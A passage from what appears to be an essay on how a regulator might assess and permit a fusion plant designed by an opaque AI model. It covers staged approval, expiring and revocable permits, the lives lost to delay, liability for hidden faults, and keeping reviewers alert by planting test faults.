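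The developer may also be able to replace the claim with one that people can check. Engineers could argue that the site can contain the energy released if the reaction becomes unstable, rather than that the reaction will stay stable. Suppose the reaction chamber never holds more than five seconds' worth of fuel (an invented limit, which engineers could enforce with narrow fuel pipes). At one gigawatt, that fuel can release 5 billion joules, as much energy as 1.2 tonnes of TNT, and engineers know how to build walls for an explosion of that size. At one terawatt, the figure is 1,200 tonnes. This argument therefore works for a small plant but probably not for the full-size one. It also works only if the fuel in the pipes and tanks can't react, which somebody would have to test.

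The assessor should keep the safety case up to date as the design changes. Lee and colleagues propose that developers build safety cases, regulators or accredited outsiders check them, and a registry store each approved version. If such a registry had existed and Boeing had filed its redesign of MCAS, an FAA engineer could have seen that the system in the plane differed from the earlier version on file.

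### From refusal to approval

The assessor has more options than yes and no:

| Decision | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| Refuse | A check has found a serious fault that the developer cannot fix, or no site could contain a failure even of the smallest plant that works |
| Ask for a redesign | Nobody has found a serious fault, but an essential claim rests on the model's word, and a different design would let people check it |
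| Permit a small prototype | Independent evidence supports everything that engineers can check without running the plant, and the site can contain a failure of the rest |
| Permit operation under monitoring | The prototype has behaved as engineers predicted, and any remaining fault would probably give enough warning to shut the plant down |
| Approve | Similar plants have run safely for long enough to reveal slow faults, and no essential claim rests on the model's word |

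On the evidence in the safety case, the assessor should permit a one-gigawatt prototype with strong walls and little fuel, but not the full plant. If the reaction works only at a terawatt, a smaller prototype is impossible, and the assessor should refuse approval until somebody finds another way to test the reaction. An audit of the AI company would not change either decision, even at the highest AI Assurance Level, because it would not show what the reaction does.

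A permit to operate should expire, and the evidence can help set its length. Bishop and colleagues calculate that if the chance of a serious fault was initially 5%, a clean year supports 99% confidence in about eight more clean months. If 99% is enough, an eight-month permit would be reasonable, and the assessor could renew it for longer as the record grows.

The assessor must also be able to withdraw the permit. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how the self-driving car company Cruise lost its San Francisco license after another car threw a pedestrian under one of its vehicles, which then dragged them for several yards. San Francisco could manage without Cruise's cars, but a region that gets most of its electricity from one fusion plant could not simply switch it off, so a regulator might hesitate to act on an early warning. *The Open-Box Fallacy* makes revocation a condition for trusting opaque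 systems. To meet that condition here, the region would have to keep enough other power stations in working order to replace the plant.

### What delay costs

People can also die because an assessor waits. By one widely used estimate, coal power kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution. A one-terawatt plant running all year would produce 8,760 terawatt-hours, which would prevent about 215,000 deaths if it all replaced coal power. No existing grid could distribute that much power from one place, but a tenth of the benefit would still be about 21,500 lives saved a year.

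If a fault would certainly cause an accident, waiting for another check saves lives on average when:

(reduction in the chance of building a faulty plant) × (deaths in an accident) > (lives the plant would save per year) × (years of waiting)

Suppose a year of further checks would catch half of the serious faults, cutting the chance of building a faulty plant by 2.5 percentage points. The checks are then worth the delay only if an accident would kill more than 21,500 / 0.025 = 860,000 people. An explosion at a remote site would kill far fewer, so if that were the worst possible accident, by this calculation it would be better to build without the extra year of checks.

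But the estimate of deaths in an accident covers only the hazards on the list. If nobody has noticed that the plant can be used as a weapon, the true figure could be in the millions. An early disaster could also lead governments to ban the technology for decades, and the people it would have saved in that time would die. Both possibilities favor waiting, although neither is easy to quantify.

Much of the checking need not delay the project. Engineers can test coils and valves while builders lay the foundations, as long as the developer accepts that it may have to tear out some of the work. Assessors should be slower to permit steps that nobody can reverse, such as publishing the design. They might approve a prototype fairly quickly, since the company can dismantle it, but insist that the drawings stay secret for now.

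Medicine has a similar compromise. Under expanded access, the FDA can let seriously ill patients take an experimental drug before it decides whether to approve the drug for general use. Each patient can decide whether to accept the risk, whereas the fusion plant would put all its neighbors at risk, including those who objected.

### Who answers for a failure

Bloomfield and Rushby quote a law from the nearly 4,000-year-old Code of Hammurabi, which says that if a badly built house falls down and kills its owner, the builder must die. Nobody can punish an AI in a way that compensates its victims or is sure to deter its successors, so people and companies have to answer for what it designs.

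Responsibility is easy to lose track of when many people are involved. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. A jury acquitted the only employee whom prosecutors had charged. With the fusion plant, the AI company could blame the developer for using the model carelessly, the developer could blame the model, and both could point out that the assessor approved the design.

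International agreements on nuclear accidents, written for fission plants, avoid this problem by making a plant's operator liable whether or not it was at fault, usually up to a maximum amount. A new European Union directive on liability for ordinary products covers those sold after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. It also helps injured people when a product's complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove. But makers can generally escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. The developer of an opaque design could try that defense for almost any hidden fault.

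An assessor who can set conditions can deal with this before construction. The operator should accept liability even for faults that nobody could have found, and insure as much of the damage as insurers will cover. Named engineers should sign for each claim in the safety case and state what they checked themselves and what they took from the model. An honest engineer would have to write that nobody had checked the claim about the reaction, which might be enough to stop the project.

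Liability also requires records. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, whose errors were very hard to prove. Courts convicted hundreds of branch managers of theft or false accounting because the software reported shortfalls that didn't exist, and establishing that the software was at fault took nearly twenty years. The fusion plant should log every sensor reading and command, and someone other than the operator should hold a copy.

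None of this makes it safe to skip a check. A company can't pay more than it owns, so beyond a certain size a larger disaster costs it nothing extra. Even unlimited payments would not help people who have died.

### How reviewers grow careless

If the AI's first nineteen designs are sound, the people who review the twentieth will probably look less closely. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues measured this effect in a simpler task, in which people searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did and they had grown used to answering "no".

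Suppose a team that normally misses 10% of faulty designs starts missing 30%. After a clean review, the chance of a serious fault in the fusion plant would then be 1.6% instead of 0.52%. The team's reports would look the same as before, and its record would still look perfect until a faulty plant failed.

Reliable machines can have the same effect on the people who monitor them. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had people do several flight-simulator tasks at once while an automatic system watched the engines. People noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it kept switching between high and low reliability. Telling reviewers to stay alert is therefore unlikely to be enough, and their work has to change.

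The best remedy is probably to have reviewers encounter faults more often. Airport security agencies insert pictures of imaginary weapons into X-ray images of real bags, and tell the screener afterwards. Similarly, if a team reviews twenty designs a year, someone outside the team could add a serious fault to two or three of them and tell the reviewers after each review. This would keep the reviewers used to finding faults, and the faults they missed would show whether they were getting worse. The reviewers should also write down where they expect each design to be weakest before they see the model's assurance, because a confident "safe" on the first page may discourage them from looking.

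Whoever plants the faults must keep a sealed list of them and confirm that every one is gone before the drawings go to the builders.
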